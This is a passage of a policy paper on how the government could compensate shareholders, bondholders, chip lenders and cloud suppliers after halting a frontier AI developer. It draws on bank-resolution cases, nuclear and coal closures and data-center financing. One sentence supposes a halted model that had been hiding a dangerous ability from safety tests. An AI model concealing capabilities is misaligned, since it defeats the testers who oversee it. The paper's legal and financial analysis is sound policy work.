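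Deloitte estimated that the junior bondholders would have received nothing in a liquidation, but the margin was small. In its most favorable case, the ordinary unsecured creditors would have been €3.3 billion short, and if the liquidator had raised about 3% more, the junior bondholders would have started to receive something. Slower sales raised more money, but Deloitte thought it unreasonable to make creditors wait longer than seven years. Its estimate also favored the bondholders by ignoring the damage that liquidating a large bank would have done to the Spanish economy. The finding was therefore probably right, though it depended on several judgments that another valuer might have made differently.

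Deloitte took a year to deliver its report. The board then invited comments, received 2,856 submissions and made its final decision in March 2020, almost three years after the sale. The EU's General Court dismissed the investors' challenges in November 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Resolution of Banco Popular* (2023), the judges upheld Deloitte's independence and method and found no "manifest errors" in its valuation of the assets. A court that looks only for manifest errors leaves most of the judgments to the valuer, so after a halt, a court or an unconnected agency should appoint the valuer.

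### SNS Reaal's bondholders

A Dutch court also assumed bankruptcy when it valued the bonds of SNS Reaal, a banking and insurance group, but reached a very different result. The Dutch state nationalized the group in February 2013, taking its shares and junior bonds. The finance minister offered the holders nothing, arguing that the group would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

Under Dutch law, the minister's compensation offer in the SNS Reaal nationalisation went to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialized court in Amsterdam. In July 2013 the court found the minister's reasoning inadequate and said it would appoint its own experts, according to Mondaq's *Dutch Enterprise Chamber issues ruling on SNS Reaal nationalisation*.

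*Getting Compensation After a Bank Bailout* (2023), by Jones Day, a law firm that represented some of the bondholders, explains how the experts reached their figure. They agreed that the group would have gone bankrupt, since it no longer met its capital requirements and a private rescue had fallen through. But they thought the trustees would have collected the bank's loans slowly instead of selling them in a hurry. A bankrupt Dutch company stops owing interest to its creditors while its borrowers must keep paying interest on their loans, so collecting the loans over a long period would almost certainly have raised enough to repay the creditors in full.

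The court then had to decide what a buyer would have paid in 2013 for a bond that would be repaid years later. For the bank's creditors, it used the interest rate on 10-year German government bonds, one of the lowest available, because repayment was nearly certain. The rate makes a large difference. At a hypothetical 1.5% a year, €100 due in ten years is worth about €86 today, but at 10% it is worth about €39.

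The state gradually raised its figure from zero to about €10 million and then to at most €300 million, according to press reports cited by S&P Global (2021). In February 2021 the Enterprise Chamber awarded about €804 million. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance to pay compensation to holders of expropriated SNS securities* (2023) announced that the Supreme Court had upheld the award, which it put at about €805 million plus interest, and that payment would begin in May 2023. With ten years of interest, the total came to roughly €1 billion.

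SNS shareholders received nothing, although their shares had last traded at 84 cents. A shareholders' group objected that this price already reflected the risk of bankruptcy, according to DutchNews' *Court orders state to compensate SNS investors in €804m package* (2021). But a share price can also reflect hopes of a rescue, while the court was valuing the shares in a bankruptcy.

An AI developer's creditors should not expect a slow sale to help them as much as it would help a mortgage lender's creditors, because a frontier model loses value as rivals release better ones, while a mortgage keeps paying interest. The statute should probably assume that a halted developer's assets will be sold within months, except for those that bring in steady income, such as long leases.

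### The Credit Suisse bonds

Swiss officials made no comparison before they wiped out CHF 16.5 billion of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds in March 2023. AT1 bonds are bank debt designed to absorb losses in a crisis. The write-off was part of the rescue in which UBS took over the bank and shareholders kept some of their money. About 3,000 bondholders appealed.

In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked the order to write off Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds. The court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains that the bond contract's conditions for a write-off had not been met, because the bank still had enough capital and the government's help had dealt with its shortage of cash. The court also found the emergency rule behind the order unconstitutional. It has not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off, and FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, appealed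 to the Federal Supreme Court.

Even if the bondholders win that appeal, nobody knows how much they would receive. CDBF's legal commentary *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025) notes that the bonds were trading at around 30% of face value before the rescue weekend. It adds that UBS might have refused the takeover if the bonds had stayed in place, and that without the takeover the bonds might have been worthless. Damages could therefore be CHF 16.5 billion at face value, about CHF 5 billion at the market price, or nothing if the court assumes that the bank would otherwise have collapsed.

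Recent rulings have favored the government. In September 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) reported that the court had upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue. News came the next month that the court had also let the government cancel Credit Suisse managers' bonuses, overturning the same lower court that had ruled for the bondholders. According to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026), the Supreme Court criticized the lower court for reading the law too narrowly. The bond case was still pending on October 22, and the bondholders could still win because their bonds had written conditions for a write-off, whereas a bonus is extra pay for good results.

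They have also tried courts outside Switzerland. Frank's *CS-Übernahme* (2026) reported in July that a New York appeals court had rejected a suit against Switzerland. Investors have filed at least nine notices of dispute under investment treaties, according to press reports cited in IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026). Foreign investors in an American AI developer might do the same if their country has an investment treaty with the United States, so Congress could not assume that its own claims process would handle every dispute.

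### Weights that nobody may use

Valuers normally price an asset by its replacement cost, the sale prices of similar assets, or the income it will bring in. None of these methods works well for the weights of a halted model.

Replacement cost is the easiest measure of a model's value to document, because the developer has records of the computing power and salaries it paid for. But training a model of the same quality becomes cheaper over time, and the final training run is only part of the cost of developing the model. There are hardly any comparable sales, since frontier developers usually sell access to their models and keep the weights. The remaining option is to estimate the model's future income, which depends on how long it stays competitive.

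Suppose a model would earn $4 billion in its first six months and half as much in each six months after that. Its remaining future earnings would be $8 billion on its release date and $4 billion six months later. If officials suspended the model on its release date and made the ban permanent six months later, valuing it on the second date would halve the owners' compensation. The statute should therefore use a valuation date before the first order, even if officials later extend or replace that order.

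The EU's rule about what the valuer may know would exclude a better model that a rival developed and released after the halt, which seems fair. But the government would also have to pay for the halted model as though it were safe, even if researchers later discovered that it had been hiding a dangerous ability that no reasonable test would have revealed at the time. Congress could let the valuer use later evidence about the model's own dangers while still excluding later changes in the market.

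Banned weights can still have value if someone may lawfully own them. If there were a 20% chance that the government would lift the ban in time for the model to earn $4 billion, a buyer might pay up to $800 million, less the cost of keeping the weights secure. If the order also forbade any transfer, the weights would be worth nothing to a trustee.

If the government paid the full value of the weights and then lifted the ban, the owners would have both the money and the model. The statute could require them to repay the model's remaining value before using it again.

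### Staff who can leave

Much of a frontier developer's value depends on employees who can leave. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a post by a former technical worker at a frontier lab writing as jhallard, argues that a handful of researchers can determine whether a company is at the frontier, and that they can easily move because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Many of them are already rich and care more about the mission and the work than about another million dollars. The post also notes that Meta had hired top researchers from its rivals at enormous cost but, as of early 2026, had not regained a place among the leading US developers. This suggests that some of the value lies in how a particular team works together.

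If a developer's researchers left within weeks of a halt, its shareholders would want compensation for the loss of the team. The government could reply that it had taken nothing, since the researchers had always been free to leave. It could add that much of their value had moved to other companies.

The valuer would need to know whether to assume that the buyer gets the staff. Under a market-value baseline, the valuer should assume so, because investors just before the order were paying for a working company. In a hypothetical Chapter 7 sale, the business has closed and most of the staff would probably leave, so valuing the weights, software and equipment without them would be more realistic.

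### Share prices from funding rounds

A private company has no daily share price. News reports usually value it by multiplying the price investors paid per new share in the latest funding round by the total number of shares. This treats every share as equally valuable, although new investors usually receive better terms than employees.

Suppose investors pay $10 billion for 5% of a developer, which gives it a headline value of $200 billion. Their shares entitle them to get their $10 billion back before other shareholders receive anything. If the company has no debts and is later sold for $40 billion, they can take $10 billion, whereas an ordinary 5% stake would bring them $2 billion. The investors paid partly for this protection, so each of the other shares was worth less than the price they paid per share, and the whole company was worth less than $200 billion. The finance researchers Will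 Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev studied 135 highly valued US startups and found that headline values exceeded their estimates of fair value by an average of 48%.

The share price from a developer's last funding round may be months old, and a cloud provider that invested in the round may have accepted a high price because it expected the developer to spend the money on the provider's computers. A valuer should check the price against sales of employees' shares, the terms of recent loans and the company's revenue.

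Even with these checks, much of the valuation would be open to dispute. jhallard puts frontier developers' valuations at about 25 times their revenue, although the companies were far from profitable. Most of that value comes from profits expected many years ahead, so the choice of interest rate would matter even more than it did for SNS Reaal. A 5% disagreement about Anthropic's May 2026 valuation would amount to $48 billion, many times the whole SNS award.

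### Evidence that claimants may not see

Claimants can challenge a valuation properly only if they know what it is based on. In the Banco Popular case, the Single Resolution Board withheld some of Deloitte's estimates about pending lawsuits because publishing them could have harmed the bank's defense. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026) reports that the Swiss Supreme Court refused to let three Credit Suisse bondholders see records of discussions between FINMA and UBS.

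Secrecy would be an even bigger problem after an AI halt. The evidence might include classified intelligence, a working method for attacking hospitals or the developer's own trade secrets. If the valuer never saw it, officials could exaggerate the danger to lower the price. The valuer should have a security clearance and full access to the evidence. Lawyers with clearance could represent claimants and would be allowed to read the evidence but not pass it on.

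### Deadlines for claims

Under the U.S. Code, the FDIC must publish a notice at the start of an OLA receivership and give creditors at least 90 days to file their claims. It must repeat the notice after one month and after two, and mail a copy to every creditor in the company's records. The FDIC has 180 days from the filing of a claim to accept or reject it, unless both sides agree in writing to extend the deadline. If the FDIC does not answer in time, the claim counts as rejected.

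The creditor has 60 days after a rejection to sue in the federal district court where the company had its main office. A creditor that filed on the last day of a 90-day window might not get an answer until about the ninth month, and would then have until the eleventh to sue. A creditor that misses the deadline to sue loses its claim. The FDIC may accept a late claim only if the creditor did not learn of the receivership in time to file and the claim can still be paid. Secured lenders can ask for a faster decision if waiting would cause them irreparable injury, which a lender with quickly aging chips as collateral might be able to show.

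Treating a receiver's silence as a rejection lets a large creditor go to court without waiting for a decision. This rule would work badly for a developer's subscribers, who might number in the millions and be owed $20 each. Hardly any of them would file a claim, let alone a lawsuit. The receiver should use the company's billing records to refund small prepayments automatically.

The 180-day limit would suit most ordinary debts, which appear in invoices and loan agreements. It would be too short for valuing the whole company, since Deloitte needed a year for Banco Popular. Congress could give the valuer a year and have the government pay the undisputed part of each claim in the meantime. A 1931 federal law does something similar for land. The government deposits its estimate of the price with a court when it takes the land, and the owner can usually withdraw the money while arguing for more.

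### Suing the United States

A claimant seeking compensation under the Fifth Amendment would use a different court. The Tucker Act of 1887 lets people sue the United States for money, and claims above $10,000 generally go to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which heard the AIG case. Claimants normally have six years to file. A judge decides the case without a jury, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit. The court generally cannot cancel a halt order.

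The Treasury normally pays the court's judgments from a permanent fund, so a winning claimant does not have to wait for Congress to vote the money. Compensation for a taking includes interest from the date of the taking, which matters because the cases are slow. AIG's largest shareholder sued in 2011 and did not lose its appeal until 2017.

A halt statute could require claimants to use its process first, and could deduct what they received from any later award. But Congress could not bind the courts to the statute's formula for a taking, because the courts decide how much compensation the Constitution requires. If the government seized a developer and the statute paid only the company's Chapter 7 value, the shareholders could still sue for its market value.

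### Arbitration and laws with no route to payment

Arbitration could be faster than a lawsuit, and the Supreme Court accepted it in Monsanto, the pesticide case. Musser points out that the Environmental Protection Agency oversaw the arbitration, and that companies could challenge the arbitrator's decision in court only as a last resort. A process like this makes courts less likely to replace the arbitrator's figure with their own.

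Congress should not copy the agency's role in Monsanto. That dispute was about sharing the cost of data, whereas a halted developer's dispute would be about how much damage the government had done. The arbitrators should therefore have no connection with the agency that ordered the halt. Congress could also require the arbitrators to choose one side's final figure, which would discourage extreme positions such as the Dutch state's original offer of zero.

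Philip Morris v. Reilly shows the risk of offering no compensation. In 2002, a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each tobacco brand but gave the companies no way to claim payment. If the law had provided one, the court could have let it take effect and left the companies to dispute the amount.

A federal halt statute would be less likely to be blocked in court, because the Tucker Act already provides a way to claim compensation unless Congress removes it. A federal law without a payment provision would probably survive, while one that barred all claims would risk an injunction. State laws are more exposed, since the Tucker Act covers only the federal government. If California gave itself the power to make developers disclose or hand over model weights, it would be wise to include a claims process. An order that only stopped a model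 from running would be safer than the Massachusetts law, because it would not reveal the developer's secrets.

### When the government breaks a financial promise

Investors might also worry that Congress would promise compensation and later change its mind. The leading case on this problem, United States v. Winstar, arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Hundreds of savings institutions, known as thrifts, were insolvent, and the federal insurance fund lacked the money to repay their depositors, so regulators persuaded healthier thrifts to take over failing ones.

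Because a failing thrift owed more than it owned, a buyer would normally have ended up short of capital. Regulators agreed to let buyers count the gap as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and write it off over up to 40 years. In 1989 Congress largely ended this arrangement. Many thrifts suddenly fell below their capital requirements, and regulators seized some of them.

In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts with three thrifts and owed them damages. Congress was free to change the law, but the government had taken on the risk that a change would stop it from keeping its promises.

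Deciding how much the government owed took much longer. One of the three, Glendale Federal, won about $909 million in the Court of Federal Claims in 1999. The Federal Circuit set that award aside in 2001 and upheld an award of $381 million in 2004, 15 years after Congress had changed the law.

A developer could get similar protection by signing a contract in which it accepted inspections and paid a fee in return for a guarantee. If Congress later canceled the guarantee, the developer could sue for damages. It would be much better placed than Allied-General, the owner of the Barnwell nuclear plant, which had official encouragement but no contract. The official who signed would need authority to commit the government. Lenders would have to sign too, or the contract would have to make clear that it was meant to benefit them. The contract should also include a formula for the compensation, to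 avoid a dispute like Glendale's.

A promise in a statute can be enforceable as well. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled for health insurers that had relied on a law under which the government "shall pay" part of their losses. Congress had refused to provide the money, but the Court held that the government still owed it and that the insurers, who were seeking more than $12 billion, could sue in the Court of Federal Claims. However, Congress could repeal a statutory guarantee before a halt, when nobody would yet have a loss to claim, so a lender making a ten-year loan to a developer would have good reason to prefer a contract.

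## Chips, data centers and the loans behind them

Most of the borrowing behind frontier AI pays for chips and data centers, and frontier developers do relatively little of that borrowing themselves. A halt order could therefore hurt lenders who have never dealt with the halted company. Their losses would depend mainly on who else could use the equipment.

### Who owns the hardware

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip purchases. These five companies are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* ranks Google first, with around 25% of all capacity sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's capacity comes from TPUs, chips it designs itself. The other four rely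 mostly on Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs.

OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity on long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A developer that rents has no chips for its creditors to sell. The cloud provider keeps the chips after a halt, and the lenders who financed them depend on the provider finding another customer. Developers may be starting to own more of their chips, since Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. The more hardware developers own, the more of the loss from a halt will fall on lenders with a direct claim on the halted company.

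### How the owners pay for it

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a 1-gigawatt data center campus costs about $41 billion. For a campus a fifth of that size, the computing equipment costs about $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the power infrastructure $0.4 billion. The five hyperscalers will probably invest more than $800 billion in 2026, the first year their investment would exceed the cash their businesses generate. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicted in January that companies would have to turn to debt.

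The simplest form of debt is an ordinary bond. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all borrowing by companies with strong credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). These bondholders have a claim on the whole hyperscaler, so halting one AI developer should hardly affect them.

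Lenders who rely on particular chips are much more exposed. The best-documented borrower is CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents GPUs to AI developers and other customers. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $3.66 billion and net interest costs of $846 million, or 23 cents for every dollar of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). The company has ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026), so it will rely even more on loans tied to individual deals.

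*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) covers seven of these loan agreements. Money from each customer deal first repays that deal's loan. CoreWeave says such loans can cover 70% to 100% of the equipment's cost. Under at least one agreement, the repayment schedule stays the same even if the customer's contract weakens.

The loans can also outlast the contracts. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that CoreWeave took out a $2.6 billion loan in August 2026 that runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three. The lenders therefore accepted that CoreWeave would need new customers for the loan's last two years. If a halt removed a customer in the first year, CoreWeave would have to look for a replacement sooner.

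### A company that owns one data center

Another method is to put a data center into a separate company, which borrows against the rent. The largest example is Hyperion, a 2-gigawatt campus for Meta. In the March 2026 draft of the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh writes that Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. The joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's total cost of roughly $30 billion.

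Lenders wanted rent until the debt falls due in 2049, but Meta did not want to commit for that long. It agreed to five four-year leases, starting in 2029, and can leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves, the owner offers the site for sale, and Meta pays any shortfall below an agreed minimum price. This promise is called a residual value guarantee. If the minimum were $20 billion and the site sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

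A guarantee like this moves the loss from the lender to the guarantor. A halt statute should subtract any guarantee payment from what the lender can claim, because otherwise the lender would collect twice. It should also specify whether the guarantor can claim in the lender's place. Meta trains its own models, so officials could halt the same company that owes the guarantee.

These promises now exceed the hyperscalers' ordinary debt. The Bank of England estimates their total exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. That figure includes debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans, and it measures obligations, not losses (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The US Federal Reserve looked at a slightly different group of seven companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. It found more than $1 trillion of leases that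 have not started, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that require payment whether or not the buyer uses the service (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026).

High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the data-center debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center builders, utilities and the funds that lend to them. A halt at one developer would affect only a small part of this exposure, but an industry-wide halt could weaken the guarantors just as lenders called on them to pay. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so officials might not know in advance which insurers or funds a halt would hurt.

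### What others could reuse

How much value is lost in a halt depends on the type of asset and on how many developers have to stop. The table gives a rough guide.

| Asset | One developer stops | All frontier developers stop training |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in a working data center | Rivals would rent them quickly | Other AI work would absorb many, at lower prices |
| TPUs | Google could use them or rent them out | Google would still have uses for many of them |
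| Finished building with a power connection | Another tenant could move in | Ordinary cloud services could use some of the space |
| Half-built site | A rival might finish it | The owner might abandon it |
| Power plant built for one campus | The next tenant would probably need it | Its value would depend on a connection to the grid |

Chips are the easiest to reuse because other customers besides frontier developers want them. Epoch AI finds that others use a lot of AI computing capacity, but that the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years. An industry-wide halt would then remove more of the demand for chips, so their resale price would be much lower than after a halt today.

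Companies can train models far from their users, so they often build training campuses where power is cheap and plentiful, but running a model for the public works better close to large cities. A ban on training would therefore reduce the value of a remote campus more than that of a data center outside a big city, even if the two held identical chips.

Independent data center owners would probably suffer before the hyperscalers did. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that if demand fell, hyperscalers might move work from rented data centers into their own. A lender to a separate company with one tenant could lose all the rent backing its loan while the tenant's own buildings stayed in use.

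A half-built site is worth little to anyone who does not need a very large data center. It may have foundations but no power, with its transformers still on order, and its cooling system may suit only the chips the original tenant chose. The most valuable part could be its place in the queue for a grid connection. A halt statute should let the owner transfer that place to a new user, which would reduce the loss and cost the government nothing.

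Officials who halted a developer because its model was dangerous might also restrict reuse of its chips, since they might not want a rival to train a similar model on them. An order that also banned the resale of the hardware, or required the owner to keep it switched off, would destroy much more of the value of the lender's collateral than a halt alone, and would strengthen the lender's constitutional claim.

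### How quickly chips lose value anyway

Chips lose value quickly even without a halt, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. An aircraft can earn money for decades, which weakens the comparison lenders often make between chip loans and aircraft leasing. Companies disagree about how long chips last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years.

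Small differences in this rate can determine whether the chips cover the loan. Suppose $100 of chips secures an $80 loan that the borrower repays in five equal annual installments of principal. After two years the borrower still owes $48. If the chips have lost 30% of their value each year, they are worth $49 and just cover the debt. If they have lost 40% each year, they are worth $36, and the lender is $12 short even though the government has taken no action.

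Nvidia has an interest in high estimates of how well its chips hold their value, since customers can borrow more if lenders believe them. Banks and investors are more cautious, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). In October, Hoffman reported in *Quinn Emanuel issues warning over data-center financing* (2026) that a law firm's memo on worst-case outcomes for data-center debt was circulating.

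A cluster of chips also needs skilled staff to keep it running. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, discusses a $5 billion debt deal for Elon Musk's xAI. The lenders may take over its 200,000-GPU cluster near Memphis after a default and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money. About 9% of such chips fail each year, or roughly 50 a day in a cluster of that size. If the technicians left after a halt, the lenders would own a cluster that was slowly breaking down. A receiver should therefore keep paying the maintenance staff until the lenders have taken over or sold the equipment.

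### A $20 billion loan against chips

Suppose a borrower buys chips for $25 billion, uses them to secure a $20 billion loan, and fails while it still owes the full amount. The table compares three cases, in billions of dollars.

| What happens | Chips resell for | Lender's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The borrower fails without a halt | 16 | 4 |
| Officials halt only this borrower | 14 | 6 |
| Officials halt every frontier developer | 7 | 13 |

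Even without a halt, the chips sell for 36% less than they cost. A halt lowers the price further because buyers know that the seller cannot lawfully use the chips, and they may worry that officials will widen the order. The $7 billion figure is only a guess at how much further the price might fall if the most eager buyers disappeared.

A halt on this borrower alone leaves the lender $6 billion short, but the halt may not have caused all of that loss. If the borrower was about to fail anyway, the lender would have lost $4 billion without the order, so the halt cost it $2 billion. If the borrower was healthy, it would have repaid the loan, so the halt cost the lender the full $6 billion.

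How much of this the guarantee covers depends on the baseline used for comparison. Apart from what it collects as an unsecured creditor, the lender would get nothing extra if the baseline were a Chapter 7 liquidation with the halt in force, and $2 billion if it were a Chapter 7 liquidation with the business still lawful. The lender would get close to $6 billion if the baseline were market value and the loan had looked safe before the order.

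A delay in releasing the chips could cost the lender as much as the halt itself. If chips lose 2.5% of their value each month, $14 billion of chips will be worth about $12 billion after six months. Bankruptcy law normally stops a lender from seizing its collateral at once, but it also entitles the lender to protection if the collateral loses value in the meantime. A halt statute should either release the chips quickly or make the receiver pay the lender for the delay.

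### Germany's nuclear exit

Governments have faced similar problems when they closed power plants that investors had expected to run for decades. In 2002 Germany gave each nuclear plant a quota of electricity that it could still produce, based on an operating life of about 32 years. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government raised the quotas enough for the plants to run an average of 12 years longer. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan a few months later, Germany canceled the increase and set a closing date for every plant.

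Three energy companies, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, challenged the new law. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it. The judges held that Germany had not expropriated the plants, because the state had not acquired any property. They also held that parliament could respond to the public's greater fear of nuclear power after Fukushima, even though nothing had changed at the German plants. An accident at an AI company abroad might similarly lead to a halt.

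The companies could not claim compensation for the extra quotas of 2010, which the court saw as a political decision in their favor, not as something they had earned with their own investment. But the court found two faults in the law. The law offered no adequate remedy for the original 2002 quotas that RWE and Vattenfall could not use up before the closing dates. It also offered nothing to companies that had invested in their plants because parliament had just extended the plants' lives. For these investments, the court protected only money spent between October 28, 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the government reversed course.

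Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but Vattenfall went back to the court, which found in 2020 that the law was inadequate and had never taken effect. In March 2021 the government and the companies settled for about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. Most of the money was for unused quotas, at about €33 per megawatt-hour. In return, Vattenfall dropped an international arbitration case in which it had demanded more than €4 billion.

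German law was probably more generous than American law would be, because it can require payment for a restriction that is not a seizure. Even so, the protection for new investment covered less than five months. General encouragement from politicians would probably not be enough, as it was not for the owner of the Barnwell plant. A developer would have a much better argument if officials formally approved a model under a law like the MONITOR Act, then withdrew the approval after the developer had bought chips to run it.

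### Germany's coal auctions

Under a 2020 law, Germany instead held auctions in which owners of hard-coal plants bid for payments to stop burning coal. Each owner named a price per megawatt of capacity, and the regulator favored bids that would cut the most carbon dioxide for the money. In the first auction, it accepted 11 bids covering 4,788 megawatts, for a total of about €317 million. The average was about €66,000 per megawatt, below the legal maximum of €165,000.

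The auction worked partly because waiting was risky. The maximum price was due to fall to €89,000 per megawatt in later rounds, and after that the government could close plants without paying. Owners of plants that were already losing money had good reason to bid low. Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015 and cost about €3 billion, was one of the successful bidders. At the highest price the regulator accepted, €150,000 per megawatt, it would have received €240 million, or 8% of that cost.

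For lignite, a dirtier kind of coal, Germany had only two large operators and negotiated with them instead. It agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion. The European Commission investigated whether these sums were too high, since they depended on estimates of profits many years ahead. Negotiation was practical with so few companies, but it gave the public less assurance about the price.

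An auction might suit a policy that reduced total computing capacity. Hundreds of data-center owners could bid to retire chips or cancel construction, and those with the fewest other uses for their chips or sites would ask for the least. The government would have to exclude chips about to wear out, or it would pay owners for equipment they were going to scrap anyway. An auction would not suit an order against one dangerous model, because the government could not choose a cheaper seller.

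### Stranded costs in US electricity

Until the 1990s, most American electric utilities had local monopolies. Regulators set prices that let the utilities recover the cost of their plants and earn a return. When governments opened the market to competition, customers could buy cheaper power from newer plants, and the utilities could no longer recover the cost of many older ones, especially nuclear plants. Common estimates of these stranded costs ranged from $100 billion to $200 billion.

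In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity sales, let utilities recover their "legitimate, prudent and verifiable" stranded costs from wholesale customers who left. It calculated the charge in this way:

stranded cost = (expected yearly revenue − market value of the power) × years of expected service

If a utility had expected $100 million a year from a customer for another five years, and could sell the same power elsewhere for $70 million, the customer owed it $150 million. The utility had to show that it had reasonably expected the customer to stay. If the contract let the customer leave after giving notice, FERC presumed that the utility had not reasonably expected the customer to stay beyond the notice period.

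The rule covered only contracts signed by July 11, 1994, unless a later contract itself provided for stranded costs. FERC had published its first proposal on that date, almost two years before the final rule. The early cutoff stopped utilities from signing new contracts just to qualify.

Many states adopted similar policies for ordinary customers. California, for example, added a charge to electricity bills that customers could not avoid by changing supplier. Some utilities profited greatly from these policies because natural gas prices later rose, making their supposedly stranded nuclear plants profitable. Texas reduced the risk of overpaying by waiting to calculate the final amounts until 2004, when it had better evidence of what the plants were worth. A halt statute could similarly provide for an early partial payment and adjust it after the chips are sold.

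Spending counts as prudent if it was reasonable given what the company knew at the time, even if it turned out badly. The Constitution does not guarantee that a company will recover every prudent investment. Two Pennsylvania utilities had spent money on nuclear plants that they canceled in 1980. The state accepted that the spending had been prudent but would not let them charge customers for it. In Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch (1989), the Supreme Court upheld that decision because the utilities' overall returns were still adequate.

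The utilities also had a better moral claim than AI investors would. Regulators had required them to serve everyone in their area and had limited their profits, so it seemed fair to limit their losses as well. Nobody has capped the profits of AI developers or their lenders. If Congress offered them similar protection, it could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a fee or a limit on interest rates.

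### Which hardware losses deserve payment

These cases suggest four tests for a halt statute: whether the owner relied on a specific government decision, whether the investment was prudent, whether others can reuse the asset, and whether the owner had notice of the risk.

Congress could apply the notice test with a cut-off date. It should follow FERC's example and use the date the bill became public, because companies would otherwise rush to sign loans before the bill passed. Chips age so quickly that protection for chips from before the cut-off would cost little after about five years. Buildings and power plants last much longer, so claims for them would need a separate time limit.

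The reliance test could then restore protection for some investments made after the cut-off. A company would qualify if it had built a data center under a federal contract or bought chips for a model that officials had approved, but not if it had only assumed the rules would stay the same.

Judging prudence would be harder than it was for utilities, because regulators had supervised those companies for decades, while nobody reviews most chip loans in advance. A fixed limit would be simpler than a hearing on each loan. Suppose the guarantee covered no more than 60% of what the borrower paid for the chips. In the example, that would be $15 billion, so a lender that recovered $14 billion could claim at most $1 billion. The limit should fall as the chips age, to discourage lenders from making five-year loans against three-year contracts, hoping the government would cover the difference.

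For the reuse test, the statute should subtract from a claim what the owner could reasonably get for the asset, even if it got less. Otherwise an owner could leave its chips idle and claim the loss from the government. After a halt at one developer, owners of GPUs in working data centers would usually have small claims because they could rent the chips to someone else. Owners of half-built sites and dedicated power plants would have the strongest claims if they had started work before the cut-off date and could find no other user.

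## Ending cloud and computing contracts

A halted developer's largest creditors would probably be the companies that supply its computing power. It may have agreed to pay them for ten or twenty years, including for capacity it does not use. How much it would still owe after a halt depends on ordinary contract law and, if the developer fails, on the receiver's powers.

The cloud provider's claim can also greatly reduce what other unsecured creditors recover. Suppose the developer owes them $30 billion and has $30 billion to share out. They recover everything if the cloud provider has no claim, but only 23 cents on the dollar if it claims $100 billion.

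### What developers have promised to pay

OpenAI had signed $730.4 billion of contracts for computing power by mid-November and Anthropic $671.5 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Microsoft came third with $70.9 billion and Meta fourth with $65.2 billion. These totals include the full value of contracts worth "up to" a stated amount, so the buyers may spend less.

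More is known about Anthropic's terms, because it had to publish them before listing its shares in November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the minimum Anthropic owes three cloud providers whether or not it uses their capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a much looser arrangement with SpaceX.

| Supplier | Anthropic must pay | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
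|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft commits such a breach, or for capacity it has not delivered |
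| SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | Initial periods end in January and March 2027 | Either side can then give 90 days' notice |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. None of the exits in the table covers a government halt, although the contracts may have general clauses about government orders.
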